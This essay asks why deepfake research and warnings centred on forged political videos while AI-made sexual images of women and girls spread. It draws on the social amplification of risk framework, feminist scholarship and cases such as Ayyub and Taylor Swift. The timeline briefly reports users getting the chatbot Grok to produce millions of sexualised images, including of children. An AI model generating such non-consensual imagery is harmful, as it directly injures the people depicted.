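# Why AI harms have fallen where threat forecasters were not looking: political deepfakes and intimate-image abuse

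## Deepfakes, threat models and the gap to be explained

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. People have used deepfakes for jokes, film effects, fraud, election tricks and sexual abuse. From 2018 on, many of the public warnings about them concerned forged videos of politicians. Meanwhile, fake sexual images of private people, mostly women and girls, became more widespread.

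A political deepfake depicts a politician or public event and is meant to influence voters or public opinion. Synthetic intimate-image abuse means making, sharing or threatening to share AI-made sexual images of a real person without that person's consent. Much of the literature uses the term NCII, for non-consensual intimate imagery, while the press tends to use "deepfake pornography". Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that activists reject the latter phrase because "pornography" suggests that the person agreed.

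### Where the word came from

In late 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes", from "deep learning" and "fake", began posting videos in which he put celebrities' faces on the bodies of porn performers. Samantha Cole, a reporter at Motherboard, the technology site of the magazine Vice, tracked him down that December and wrote the first long article about him. Cole later wrote in an essay for Vice that the method then required hundreds of pictures of one face, a video of somebody else, a good computer and a high tolerance for failure. By mid-January 2018 members of the forum had built the method into a program that beginners could use. On 7 February Reddit changed its rules to ban involuntary pornography.

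Private people were among the targets almost from the start. Forum users soon moved on from actresses to girls they had known in high school, according to another article in Vice. Cole also spoke to a lesser-known YouTube celebrity who learned of her own deepfake when viewers of middle-school age asked if it was really her.

Worry about political deepfakes followed only weeks later. Cole complained that the story "blitzed straight past sex and consent" and became one about fake news. The shift did have some basis. In a report by the US broadcaster NPR (2018), published before the Reddit ban, one speaker pointed to a demonstration in which researchers altered the facial expressions of Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin on video. Cole said in the same report that politicians, like celebrities, are easy targets because there are so many pictures of them.

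### What each kind of fake needs

Face swaps, nudify apps and voice clones differ in the source material and skill they require, and in whether anyone has to believe the result for it to cause harm.

A face swap puts one person's face on another person's body in existing footage. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) notes that early face swaps took so many pictures and so much expertise that only a few people could make them, and that those people mostly chose female celebrities. Anyone without the skill could commission a video, at an average price of $87.50 on one forum. Whether a face swap has to deceive depends on its purpose. Visitors to a forum for fake celebrity pornography know the videos are fake, but a forged video of a candidate taking a bribe works only if enough voters believe it and keep believing it after the candidate denies it.

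A nudify app is a consumer service that turns a single ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, with no skill required of the user. Gibson, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification*, examined twenty such websites as they stood in August 2024. The average price was $0.64, less than a hundredth of what people taking commissions on the forum charged. Nineteen of the twenty advertised undressing women in particular, and none checked whether the person in the photo had consented.

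Intimate deepfakes can achieve their maker's aim without fooling anyone. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) analysed requests for such images and found that many of the people asking wanted to humiliate the target in public. A picture can do that even if every classmate knows it is fake. The harm can be worse if viewers think the image is real, as it might have been with the YouTube celebrity's young audience.

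A voice clone is AI-made speech that imitates a particular person's voice. Commercial tools need only a few seconds of recorded speech to make one, according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025). As recently as 2021, *Risk governance and the rise of deepfakes* (Collins and Ebrahimi) described voices as the harder thing to fake. A voice clone does have to deceive, but often only one listener, such as a parent or a finance clerk, and only for the length of a phone call.

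That seems to be within reach. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners took a clone for the real person in roughly four cases out of five, and they recognised AI-made voices as artificial in only about three out of five. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some human and some synthetic, and did worse than chance at telling them apart. Real calls may well fool more people than these tests did, because people in a listening test know to look out for fakes and a parent who picks up the phone at night does not.

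A political deepfake can be a face swap or a voice clone, and a politician can also be the victim of a nudify app. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women and four men "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes, which is about one in six of the women. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. The broad wording also covers other hits, including portraits placed next to a link to a nudify app and search results for pages that no longer existed. A fake nude of a legislator is synthetic intimate-image abuse whatever its purpose, and it is also a political deepfake if its maker wants to turn voters against her.

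### Threat models, forecasts and counts

A threat model is a structured statement of who might misuse a system, against whom, how and with what harm. Suppose a school puts portraits of its pupils on its public website and wants to know what could go wrong with AI. In one threat model, a prankster might clone the head teacher's voice to announce a false closure, and everyone misses a day of lessons. In another, a boy might use a nudify app on a classmate's portrait from the website and humiliate her in a group chat until she stops coming to school. Both are plausible, but a school that considers only false closures will agree on a password for announcements and leave the portraits online.

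Raza (2026) argues in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that computer scientists who build deepfake detectors settled on one threat between 2017 and 2019, a forged video of a public figure, and kept their focus there. Raza sorted 389 papers on detection methods from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Of these, 276 (71%) dealt with video of public figures, and one dealt with sexual images that people make of their peers. Raza sorted the papers using keyword rules, with no separate check by hand, and the sample includes few papers from security conferences, where Gibson and colleagues published. The count of one therefore certainly understates research on the abuse in general. For detection research, though, the gap is so large that it would remain even if many papers had been missed or misclassified.

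A threat model is a claim about what could happen. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists threat modelling and incident reporting as separate practices, according to a summary by the policy institute IISD. The distinction matters here because warnings about political deepfakes and figures on intimate-image abuse are mostly expressed in different units.

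In a January 2024 forecast, the World Economic Forum ranked AI-driven misinformation as the leading global risk for the next two years. If the harm a forecast predicts has not occurred, the forecast may have been wrong or early, or it may have led people to prevent the harm.

An incident count includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported, so it depends heavily on who notices them. Raza writes that a wave of sexual deepfakes in South Korea in August 2024 involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims. A news report from that October, which Raza also cites, gives the education ministry's figure for the year as 799 students and 31 teachers. The ministry presumably knew only about those who had come forward.

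Counts also tend to over-represent famous victims. Cui and colleagues say this is because private victims are scattered, their images circulate in small circles, and the public takes little interest. Their own count came from a forum with no rule about targets. Of the 24,105 sexual fakes they collected there in early 2026, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, against 4.7% in earlier research. This comparison exaggerates the change because the earlier figure comes from a site that allowed only celebrities as targets. The figures also count files rather than people, and one user can make hundreds of files of a single classmate. The same caution applies to figures for website visits.

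Prevalence is the share of a population that has experienced a harm, and researchers estimate it by survey. If 30 of 1,000 randomly chosen pupils say somebody has made a fake nude of them, the estimate is 3%, even if none of them told a teacher. A survey still misses pupils who do not know that a fake nude of them exists.

Counts and surveys both measure realised harm, meaning harm that has happened to identifiable people or institutions. As early as 2021, Collins and Ebrahimi, writing for the International Risk Governance Center, discussed both realised and forecast harm. They wrote that the individuals harmed by deepfakes were "almost always women", while many of the harms under discussion were still "possibilities rather than documented facts".

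One possible explanation for the mismatch is salience bias, the tendency to judge a risk larger because examples of it are vivid or widely reported. Raza describes how this could work. One fake video of a head of state leads to international reporting, hearings and calls for research proposals, while a fake nude of a pupil is only counted in a total in an annual report. If researchers and officials respond to the publicity each case receives, they will neglect a harm that consists of many little-publicised cases.

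Heavy coverage does not prove bias, however. A tail risk, an unlikely event that would do very large harm, can deserve more attention than past cases suggest. Showing salience bias is much harder than counting headlines, because it requires evidence that people gave political deepfakes more weight than the likelihood and size of the harm could justify.

### The gap and four explanations of it

After 2018, then, warnings and detection research concentrated on forged video of public figures. In 2024 the United States, India, Indonesia, the United Kingdom and the European Union all held elections, and Raza finds no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a result. The claim covers video only, and a sound recording from Slovakia leaves some room for argument. Over the same years the fake nude went from a hobbyist's project to something a schoolboy could buy for less than a dollar. The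 main dates are these:

- December 2017: Cole reports on the Reddit user "deepfakes".
- February 2018: Reddit bans involuntary pornography. Press coverage has already turned to fake news.
- 2019: An undressing app that works only on pictures of women has more than 95,000 active users, by Ding and colleagues' account. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron publish an article on deepfakes as a threat to privacy, democracy and national security, which Raza credits with setting the terms of the policy debate. A fraudster with a cloned voice persuades a chief executive to transfer €220,000.
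- September 2023: A fake recording of the Slovak party leader Michal Šimečka circulates during the media silence before an election.
- Early 2024: Sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift flood the social network X, where one post gets over 45 million views in 17 hours. The World Economic Forum publishes its ranking. A robocall in New Hampshire imitates President Biden's voice, and an employee of the engineering firm Arup pays out $25 million after a video call on which all the other participants are fake.
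- August 2024: The wave of sexual deepfakes in South Korean schools becomes public. More than 80% of the suspects whom the authorities identify are minors.
- December 2025: Users of X get its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of women and girls. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million such images in 11 days, 23,000 of them of children.
- 2 December 2026: A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent takes effect in the EU, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announces. On the same morning Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, finds nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites still within reach of users in Germany and Italy.

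There are four proposed explanations for the gap. The amplification view is that scientists, newspapers and agencies strengthened warnings about political deepfakes as they passed them on, and weakened warnings about sexual ones. A second view is that institutions discounted the abuse because its victims were mostly women and girls with little power to make anyone listen. The incentives view is that abusers chose fakes that are easy to make and work without fooling anybody, while researchers chose topics with plentiful data and good prospects for publication. Finally, some hold that the attention to politics was justified, because a single forgery at the wrong moment could do enormous damage and the warnings may have helped to prevent it.

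These explanations are partly compatible. Amplification and the low standing of the victims explain where attention went, but they explain little about why the abuse grew. The incentives view is meant to explain both. Only the defence of the political focus directly contradicts the others, and only if they also claim that the attention was misplaced.

These views differ on several questions of fact. One is whether the early forecasters overlooked intimate-image abuse or mentioned it without pursuing it. Another is whether people tried to swing elections with deepfakes and failed, or whether few people tried. The incentives view holds only if attempts were rare. The case for the attention paid to politics could hold either way, but it requires some evidence that a successful attempt would have done great harm, or that the defences prevented one.

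Famous victims also provide a useful test. If fame attracts news coverage that leads to action, sexual deepfakes of singers and members of parliament should have drawn a response that deepfakes of schoolgirls did not. If even powerful women got little help, the problem may be how institutions regard this kind of harm to any woman. It also matters whether, and how quickly, research and law responded once the abuse was obvious. The victims of other AI harms, such as voice-clone fraud, include finance staff and grandparents of both sexes. If forecasters were just as slow to take those harms seriously, the low standing of women and girls cannot be the whole explanation.

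## The view that social processes amplified one risk and muted the other

The amplification view takes its vocabulary from research on nuclear power and toxic chemicals. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why risks that experts rate as minor can provoke great public concern and heavy costs. Their leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radioactivity it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter regulation and reduced the operation of reactors worldwide. The public can also take little interest in well-documented dangers. In the 1980s these included indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and driving without a seat belt.

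The authors use "amplification" for both strengthening and weakening a signal, a sense they borrowed from communications theory. Writers on risk usually call the weakening "attenuation". A signal is any information about a risk, whether from personal experience or from somebody else. It passes through "amplification stations", which are people or bodies that receive the information, change it and pass it on.

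A message about a risk can carry facts, inferences, value judgements and symbols, and a station can alter each of them. One example is the news that a video of a former president insulting his successor is fake. The facts are what the video shows and who says it is fake. A reporter may infer that anyone could soon do the same to a candidate, and an editorial may add the judgement that no democracy can tolerate this. A phrase like "fake news" adds a symbol, with the associations it had in 2018. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols was the most powerful single way to strengthen or weaken a message.

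### From a signal to a reaction

In the framework, information about a risk first travels through society, and society then responds to it. The information passes through stations, which include the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, the news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders, and people's friends and colleagues. Everyone who receives the information is also a station.

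The paper proposed seven steps from a signal to an action. Suppose a leaflet about radon arrives at a house. The owner first has to notice it among the rest of the post, which is the filtering step, and then work out what it means. She decides how worried to be, probably by a rule of thumb such as whether she has heard of anyone dying of radon. She weighs that worry against things she cares about, like her children's health and the price of the house. She asks her neighbours, who have never tested their own homes. Then she forms an intention, and finally she either buys a test kit or throws the leaflet away. The signal can fade at any of these steps without anyone trying to suppress it.

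Four attributes of information about a risk affect how much it amplifies that risk. Volume matters whether or not the information is accurate, because repeated stories hold attention on one problem and keep it off others. Dispute matters because people who watch experts argue begin to doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Dramatization makes an event easier to remember and imagine, as when a report during the Three Mile Island accident warned that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days. Symbolic connotations are the images a term brings to mind, such as the mushroom cloud for nuclear energy. Researchers gave these attributes little close study for three decades, even though they produce the amplification in the framework, according to a restatement by Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), *The social amplification of risk framework*.

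In the second stage people interpret the information and react to it, and the 1988 paper describes four pathways:

- Heuristics and values: people use mental shortcuts and their own priorities to decide which risks count.
- Group relationships: once a risk becomes an issue between political or social groups, they keep it in public view, and their rhetoric hardens.
- Signal value: people may read an event as a sign that worse, or something new, is coming.
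- Stigma: a place or technology acquires a bad image and people avoid it, as happened to Love Canal, a neighbourhood on a chemical dump in New York State.

Signal value explains why the size of a reaction can have little to do with the number of deaths. A train wreck may kill many people but disturb few beyond their families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm people who have never been near one, because they take it to mean that the people in charge neither understand nor control the hazard.

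Reactions to a risk have effects of their own, which the authors compare to ripples from a stone in a pond. In the 1980s Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French cheesemakers were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than a quarter. These effects can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are by far the riskiest phases of operation.

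### How a risk stays quiet

Attenuation is useful because nobody could get through a day while attending to every hazard in it. It becomes harmful when it blocks protection that people need. Most research on the framework has dealt with amplification, although Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that attenuation is just as prevalent.

One case in the 1988 paper is closely relevant to deepfake research. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was intensely worried about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those two routes, although it knew that airborne emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source of exposure. As a result, politicians, reporters and the public heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water, but not about those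 from the air.

Public concern about ethylene dibromide had already shaped what experts measured, contrary to the usual account in which experts measure a risk properly and the public then gets it wrong. The case also shows that an assessor can know about a hazard and still leave it out of the assessment. If something similar happened with deepfakes, researchers could have known about fake nudes in 2018 and still built detectors for forged speeches. Evidence that early forecasters mentioned the abuse would then do little to refute the amplification view, which also has to account for what they chose to study next.

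Researchers have studied the news media more than any other station. In *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979), the psychologists Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted reports of deaths in two local newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. Disease killed about 16 times as many Americans as accidents did, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about fatal accidents. The coverage had a correlation of about 0.7 with people's estimates of how often each cause killed, and the correlation was stronger when Combs and Slovic held the true death rates constant.

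Those estimates came from experiments that Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) reported in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. Participants overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also exaggerated certain causes relative to others that were equally common. The researchers attributed the errors partly to disproportionate exposure. Telling participants to correct for the bias did not help, which suggests that reminding threat forecasters that headlines mislead may not improve their models.

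A correlation cannot show that newspapers caused the mistakes. Editors may print what readers already find frightening, in which case those fears would explain both the coverage and the estimates. The 2022 restatement similarly complains that in later work, researchers have put more effort into measuring coverage than into finding out how it changes minds.

Chronic diseases account for about 70% of deaths in the United States, but homicide and terrorism still get more news coverage, Gardiner and Allan report in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. Our World in Data acknowledges in *Does the news reflect what we die from* that nobody should expect coverage to match the distribution of deaths perfectly. A murder is more newsworthy than a heart attack at 84, and a forged speech by a head of state would be newsworthy even if it harmed no one.

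Newspapers are only part of the reason some hazards grow large before anyone reacts. In "Hidden Hazards", an essay in Mayo and Hollander's *Acceptable evidence* (1991), Roger and Jeanne Kasperson described five kinds of hidden hazard. Some are global and elusive, with diffuse causes and effects that arrive late. Ideological hazards stay hidden because shared values make the damage look normal or the benefits look large. Marginal hazards fall on people at the edges of a society, who are out of sight of those at its centre and often have few means of coping. A fourth kind does much of its damage through secondary effects that standard assessments leave out. The fifth kind threatens values and ways of life faster than institutions can adapt.

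Fake nudes in a school group chat fit the marginal type fairly well, because the victims are teenagers and the adults who edit newspapers or sit on research committees are not in the chat. The type fits the many adult women among the victims less well, since women are not a small minority. The gender-based explanation addresses whether institutions treat them as marginal anyway.

### Obama, Pelosi and Ayyub

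Three videos from 2018 and 2019 show how the framework would apply to deepfakes. In April 2018 the news site BuzzFeed released one in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump in crude terms. Partway through, the screen split to show the film director Jordan Peele speaking the words, which revealed the fake to anyone still watching. BuzzFeed and Peele meant the video as a warning. They made it with FakeApp, a program for beginners that had come out of the Reddit forum for fake celebrity pornography three months earlier.

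In May 2019, a clip spread in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed to slur her words. The Washington Post found that somebody had slowed a real speech to about 75% of its original speed and adjusted the pitch of her voice. These edits required no AI, so the clip was not a deepfake. One copy on Facebook drew more than two million views within days.

Rana Ayyub is an Indian investigative journalist and a critic of the country's governing party. In April 2018, the same month as the Obama video, she spoke on international television about the rape and murder of an eight-year-old girl in Kathua, in northern India. Soon afterwards people began sharing a pornographic video with Ayyub's face on it, and then her phone number. She later wrote that she had gone to hospital with palpitations, that the police were reluctant to take her complaint, and that she had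 become more careful about what she posted.

Of the three, only the Ayyub video was a deepfake used to attack a person. The other two became standard examples in the debate over political deepfakes, although one was a public warning and the other an ordinary edit.

The framework's steps give several reasons for the difference, starting with filtering. The Obama video was easy to let through because it was short and funny, showed a famous face, and included its own moral. A newspaper could embed it, or show the two Pelosi clips side by side, and readers could see the trick for themselves. No responsible newspaper could show Ayyub's video, because every showing would have repeated the abuse. This limited the volume of coverage regardless of what editors thought of her, and the same limit applies to every case of synthetic intimate-image abuse.

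The next steps are decoding and inference. A slowed-down speech is trivial in itself, but commentators made it important by inferring that if such a crude edit could mislead people, AI would do far worse. They could have drawn a similar inference from Ayyub's case, that anyone with a computer could now try to drive a critic out of public life. But reporters who used the word "porn" added a symbol to the facts, one that suggests a sexual matter between private people.

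The Pelosi clip also drew more coverage because people disagreed about it, and a disputed harm can stay in the news longer than one that everyone condemns. YouTube removed the clip, while Facebook left it up and reduced its distribution. People then argued over whether platforms should judge what is true, and each new statement gave reporters another story. Few people would openly defend the video targeting Ayyub, so reporters had much less disagreement to cover.

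Group relationships, one of the response pathways, also amplified the political risk and muted the intimate one. Pelosi led one party in the House and supporters of the other shared the clip, so both sides had reasons to keep talking about it. A private victim has no party to keep the discussion going. Ayyub had well-organised opponents, but they were the people most eager to spread the video and had no wish to publicise it as a risk.

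Signal value, the extent to which people take an event as a warning of worse to come, may explain the most. Many people took the political fakes as a first sign that nobody would be able to trust video again. Fake intimate images looked more like the sexual harassment that women in public life already faced, terrible for the woman but entirely familiar. That reading was partly a mistake, because both kinds of fake used the same new technology. An attacker no longer needed a real intimate picture, so a woman could not protect herself by never taking one.

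Stigma works differently here than in the 1988 paper, which describes polluted places that people shun, where a bad image adds to the damage and draws attention to the hazard. With fake nudes, much of the shame falls on the person in the picture. She may tell no one, and then the first station in the chain passes nothing on. A pupil can avoid publicity this way more easily than a polluted town can.

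The last step is action. The US House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes about three weeks after the Pelosi clip appeared, and the clip came up. A group of UN human rights experts called on India to protect Ayyub. That was more than most victims got, but it led to no comparable inquiry into the technology.

Ayyub's story did spread, which complicates the view that the risk of intimate-image abuse was muted. She told it in the New York Times within weeks, and the law professor Danielle Citron opened a 2019 TED talk with it, titled *How deepfakes undermine truth and threaten democracy*. Citron had worked on sexual privacy for years and described the abuse at length, but anyone who saw only the title would have assumed the talk was about politics. In the framework's terms, the talk was a station that passed on the facts of Ayyub's case but changed the symbol attached to them.

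American state law fits the amplification view even less well. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish deceptive deepfake videos of candidates shortly before an election, and Virginia extended its law against sharing intimate images to cover fake ones. California passed a law on each problem in the same week. If concern about elections had completely crowded out concern about the abuse, legislators would not have acted on both in one year. The muting seems to have been stronger in some circles than in others. The 1988 paper allows for that, because it predicts that personal networks and professional groups will arrive at different levels of concern. For example, girls at a school may know about a nudify app before any government minister does.

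Publicity can also do harm, which the framework's account of ripples helps to describe. In June 2019 Vice reported on DeepNude, an early nudify app. So many people tried to use it that its site went down, and its maker withdrew it within about a day. Copies then spread online. Kasperson and colleagues had warned that attention to a hazard can lead someone to replicate it, and Vice's article, written to expose the abuse, presumably brought the app some of its customers. Coverage that drew less attention to the app, for instance by keeping its name out of the headline, might have done less harm.

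### Taylor Swift as a test

The Pelosi and Ayyub cases differ in the victim's fame, the kind of harm, the country and the purpose of the video, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of fame. A better test would compare victims of the same harm who differ only in fame. The sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift that spread widely on X in January 2024 come fairly close to providing one.

Swift's case drew far more attention than the same abuse of unknown girls, as we would expect if attention follows status. Months earlier, fake nudes of more than 20 girls had come to light in Almendralejo, a town in Spain, and then others of pupils at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Both cases made international news, but neither led a platform to block searches for the victims' names, as X did for Swift for about two days. The White House press secretary called the spread of the Swift images alarming.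 Within a week, senators from both parties had introduced the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue.

AIDS is an older parallel. It killed gay men, drug users and members of minorities in the United States for years while politicians kept quiet about it. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, write that the Reagan administration began to treat the epidemic as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. They use AIDS as an example of a creeping crisis, a threat that builds over a long time, is foreshadowed by earlier events and never gets an adequate response. Attention may then jump at a tipping point. Hudson's death made the disease feel close to people who had thought it remote, although it was no more dangerous than before.

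However, Swift's case differs from the schoolgirls' cases in more than fame. An enormous number of people saw the images of her. Her fans organised to bury the pictures under other posts, which made the fans a large and very active amplification station. The images also spread publicly on a platform full of journalists, while pictures of pupils usually move through private chats.

A better comparison is between the reactions to deepfakes of Swift in 2017 and in 2024. The Reddit user "deepfakes" had already put her face into pornographic videos when Cole first wrote about him in December 2017. Swift was among the most famous singers in the world then too, yet the White House made no statement and no bill followed within the week. Her fame alone therefore cannot explain the reaction in 2024. By then, the fakes had moved from a specialist forum to a mainstream platform, and the tools had become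 much easier to use. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the public was also ready to see any AI incident as a sign of things to come, so the same kind of event had a higher signal value.

Public attention has not always depended on a victim's fame. In *Deepfake Pornography Goes to Washington* (2024), the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, reported sexual deepfakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. The finding caused less of a stir than Swift's case, although the women were prominent and had political staff. The wave of sexual deepfakes in South Korean schools in August 2024 caused a comparable stir without a celebrity victim, evidently because of the number of cases, a list of affected schools and parents' fear. The South Korean parliament passed a law against possessing or watching sexual deepfakes in September.

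Public attention to a harm does not always lead to action. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in July 2024, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The Take It Down Act did become federal law, in May 2025, and requires platforms to remove intimate images, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request. Its sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, built his case around Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl whose family had spent months trying to get fake nudes of her removed from Snapchat. The First Lady, Melania Trump, also campaigned for the bill. By then, the status of the people speaking for a victim may have mattered more than the victim's own.

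These cases support a weaker claim than "attention follows status". A famous victim can draw attention to a harm quickly when the public is already uneasy about the technology and the images are publicly visible. Ordinary victims can also draw attention to it, but apparently only when there are many of them or someone important supports them.

The framework also fits the Swift episode badly in one respect. Kasperson and colleagues distinguish a harmful event from the signals people send about it. A radiation leak, for example, does not get bigger when a newspaper reports it. With sexual deepfakes, passing on the image is part of the harm, so every view of the Swift images both spread word of the abuse and added to it. Much of that spread may not have resulted from human decisions. Kasperson and colleagues noted in 2022 that platforms' algorithms promote some material and limit the visibility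 of other material, and they wondered how far such amplification is still social.

### Can the framework be wrong?

The framework fits the press coverage after 2018, but this is weak evidence for it, because it would have explained the opposite pattern just as easily. If the press had filled its pages with fake nudes and ignored forged speeches, its proponents could have said that sex and celebrity dramatise a story, that a threat to schoolgirls carries strong symbols, and that an app that undresses strangers has high signal value as an unfamiliar technology. They could also have said that forged speeches drew little attention because they passed for one more political lie.

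Critics have long said that the framework works only in hindsight, and its authors partly agree. In 1988 they left open whether a full theory would ever predict public responses to a new risk. The 2022 restatement explicitly calls it a framework and not a theory. By this account it can be useful without predicting anything, because it helps researchers organise what they know about perceptions and behaviour and suggests hypotheses they can test by other means.

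That reply is reasonable if the framework is a tool, but awkward if it is meant as an explanation. A study of the US opioid crisis by Cantor and colleagues, described in the restatement, shows the framework's limits. They found that it helped them make sense of the muted public response before 2011, when warning signs were accumulating and the crisis was growing. But they could not use it to judge whether society's responses were appropriate, and they found it of little use for understanding economic incentives, which they thought economic theory handled better. Both gaps matter for deepfakes, because whether political deepfakes received too much attention is a question about appropriateness, and the sellers of nudify apps respond to economic incentives.

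Some evidence indicates that the process is less arbitrary than the critics suggest. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response* compared 128 hazard events by their physical consequences, media coverage, public perceptions and wider economic and social effects. It concluded that amplification did much to shape those effects and that it varied systematically with characteristics of the hazards. If so, someone who knows the characteristics should be able to predict at least part of the response. But a database of hazard events contains only hazards that somebody noticed, so it can help explain why one known event got more attention than another but provides little information about harms that went unnoticed.

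A fair test for deepfakes would need the same discipline. Before looking at the coverage, researchers could take a large set of incidents and record how famous the victim was, whether newspapers could show the material, whether anyone disputed the facts and how unfamiliar the method seemed. They would then have to predict, still without seeing the coverage, which incidents drew the most. If incidents with matching descriptions turned out to have received very different coverage, that would be evidence against the view.

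The other main objection concerns the word "distortion". The anthropologist Steve Rayner and the science-policy scholar Arie Rip argued that the framework starts from a correct expert estimate and treats everything afterwards as interference. Sceptical Scot's *It was like the Titanic* (2019) makes a similar complaint, using the framework to represent the popular picture of a hype-crazed media that stirs up fuss over small dangers. But the 1988 paper explicitly rejects the division between "true" and "distorted" risk, because social responses help to determine how large a risk is.

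The authors had good reason to say so, because the technical estimate for Three Mile Island left out most of the damage from the accident, and they thought the public reaction brought the estimate closer to the full amount. But they don't apply this position consistently. They introduce the problem as one of risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts", and their ethylene dibromide example makes sense only if petrol fumes really were an important source of exposure that the agency should have pursued. Nobody could say that society had underestimated a hazard without some independent measure of it.

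The 2022 restatement replies by citing work by Busby, Duckett and others, who do not look for the correct estimate of a risk. They study how groups form views of a risk that other groups contest, and how each group explains the others' reactions. A researcher in this tradition would ask why election officials and schoolgirls worry about different deepfakes, without judging who is right. This is a coherent answer to Rayner and Rip, but anyone who adopts it can no longer say that forecasters suffered from salience bias, because a bias is a departure from a correct estimate.

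Proponents of the amplification view therefore have two options. They can describe how warnings about political deepfakes gained strength as they passed through laboratories, newsrooms and committees, and leave open whether that was justified. Or they can argue that the warnings gained too much strength, which requires a measure of harm from outside the framework. If the measure is the number of people already harmed, fake nudes were plainly the more neglected problem. The answer is less obvious if the measure is expected harm, because that includes the small chance that a forgery changes the result of an election. Either measure also has to include the secondary effects described in the framework, such as lost trust in genuine recordings or a girl who stops going to school.

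## The view that the victims' low standing explains the neglect

Feminist scholars of law and media give a blunter explanation than the amplification view. They argue that nobody needed to be alerted to the abuse, because the first widely known deepfakes were sexual videos of women who had not consented to them. In their view, institutions knew about the abuse but gave it little weight because the victims were women and the setting was sexual, which let officials and editors treat it as smut.

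There is good evidence that people knew deepfakes were harming women. On 12 November 2019 a fake video showed Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, endorsing his election opponent Jeremy Corbyn. That day, *It's not male politicians who edited "deepfake" videos target* (2019), in the magazine Prospect, argued that politicians should also consider the harm the technology was already doing to women. In an interview with Reissman, *What Is Deepfake Porn and Why Is It Thriving*, the communication scholar Sophie Maddocks cites a 2019 count by the company Deeptrace, which found 14,678 deepfake videos online. Of these, 96% were pornographic, and all the pornographic ones showed women.

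The abuse was known about, but it was not at the centre of the discussion. Gockel (2024), in *The Current State of Pornographic Deepfakes*, summarises a 2019 article in which the legal scholar Rebecca Delfino argued that the media discussed political deepfakes far more and that political attention and resources followed. Gockel also reports that Burkell and Gosse (2020), in *Politics and porn*, found that news coverage of the problem hardly ever mentioned misogyny. Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, reviewed 64 studies, mostly from psychology and the social sciences, and concluded that much of the academic research also overlooked the gendered nature of the abuse.

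None of this shows why the harm was neglected. People can neglect a harm they know about for many reasons. A computer scientist, for example, may build detectors for forged speeches simply because footage of politicians is easy to get. Showing that the victims' low standing explains the neglect also requires evidence about how people judge these victims and this kind of injury.

### Consent and deception

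The scholars place synthetic intimate-image abuse within "image-based sexual abuse", their term for taking, making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. The term also covers leaked private photos, secret recordings and crude photomontages, all of which are older than deepfakes. In 2007 harassers sent a software developer and blogger rape and death threats, circulated doctored pictures of her and posted her home address. She suspended her blog and cancelled her public appearances. Stephan (2025), in *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*, recounts the case alongside Danielle Citron's remark that women are often "canaries in the coal mine" for new digital tools. On this view, a nudify app is a faster and cheaper way to do something men were already doing to women.

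Scholars who hold this view also think that asking whether a sexual deepfake is real or fake misses the injury, which is that somebody made and spread a sexual image of a woman without her consent. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) reports that few people believed the video of Rana Ayyub was genuine, yet it still brought her rape threats and a torrent of sexual abuse. A perfect detector could have labelled the video a fake within seconds and spared her very little of that, because detectors protect viewers from being fooled, not the person depicted.

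Philosophers have tested this idea on harder cases. Suppose a man makes a fake nude of a colleague, looks at it alone and deletes it. He deceives nobody, and she never finds out. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) asks what could be wrong with merely making such an image if it causes no identifiable harm. One answer, from the philosopher Carl Öhman, is that the single image is inseparable from a practice that systematically degrades women. Adrienne de Ruiter, writing about shared images, appeals to a right to "digital self-representation", a person's say over how she appears to others.

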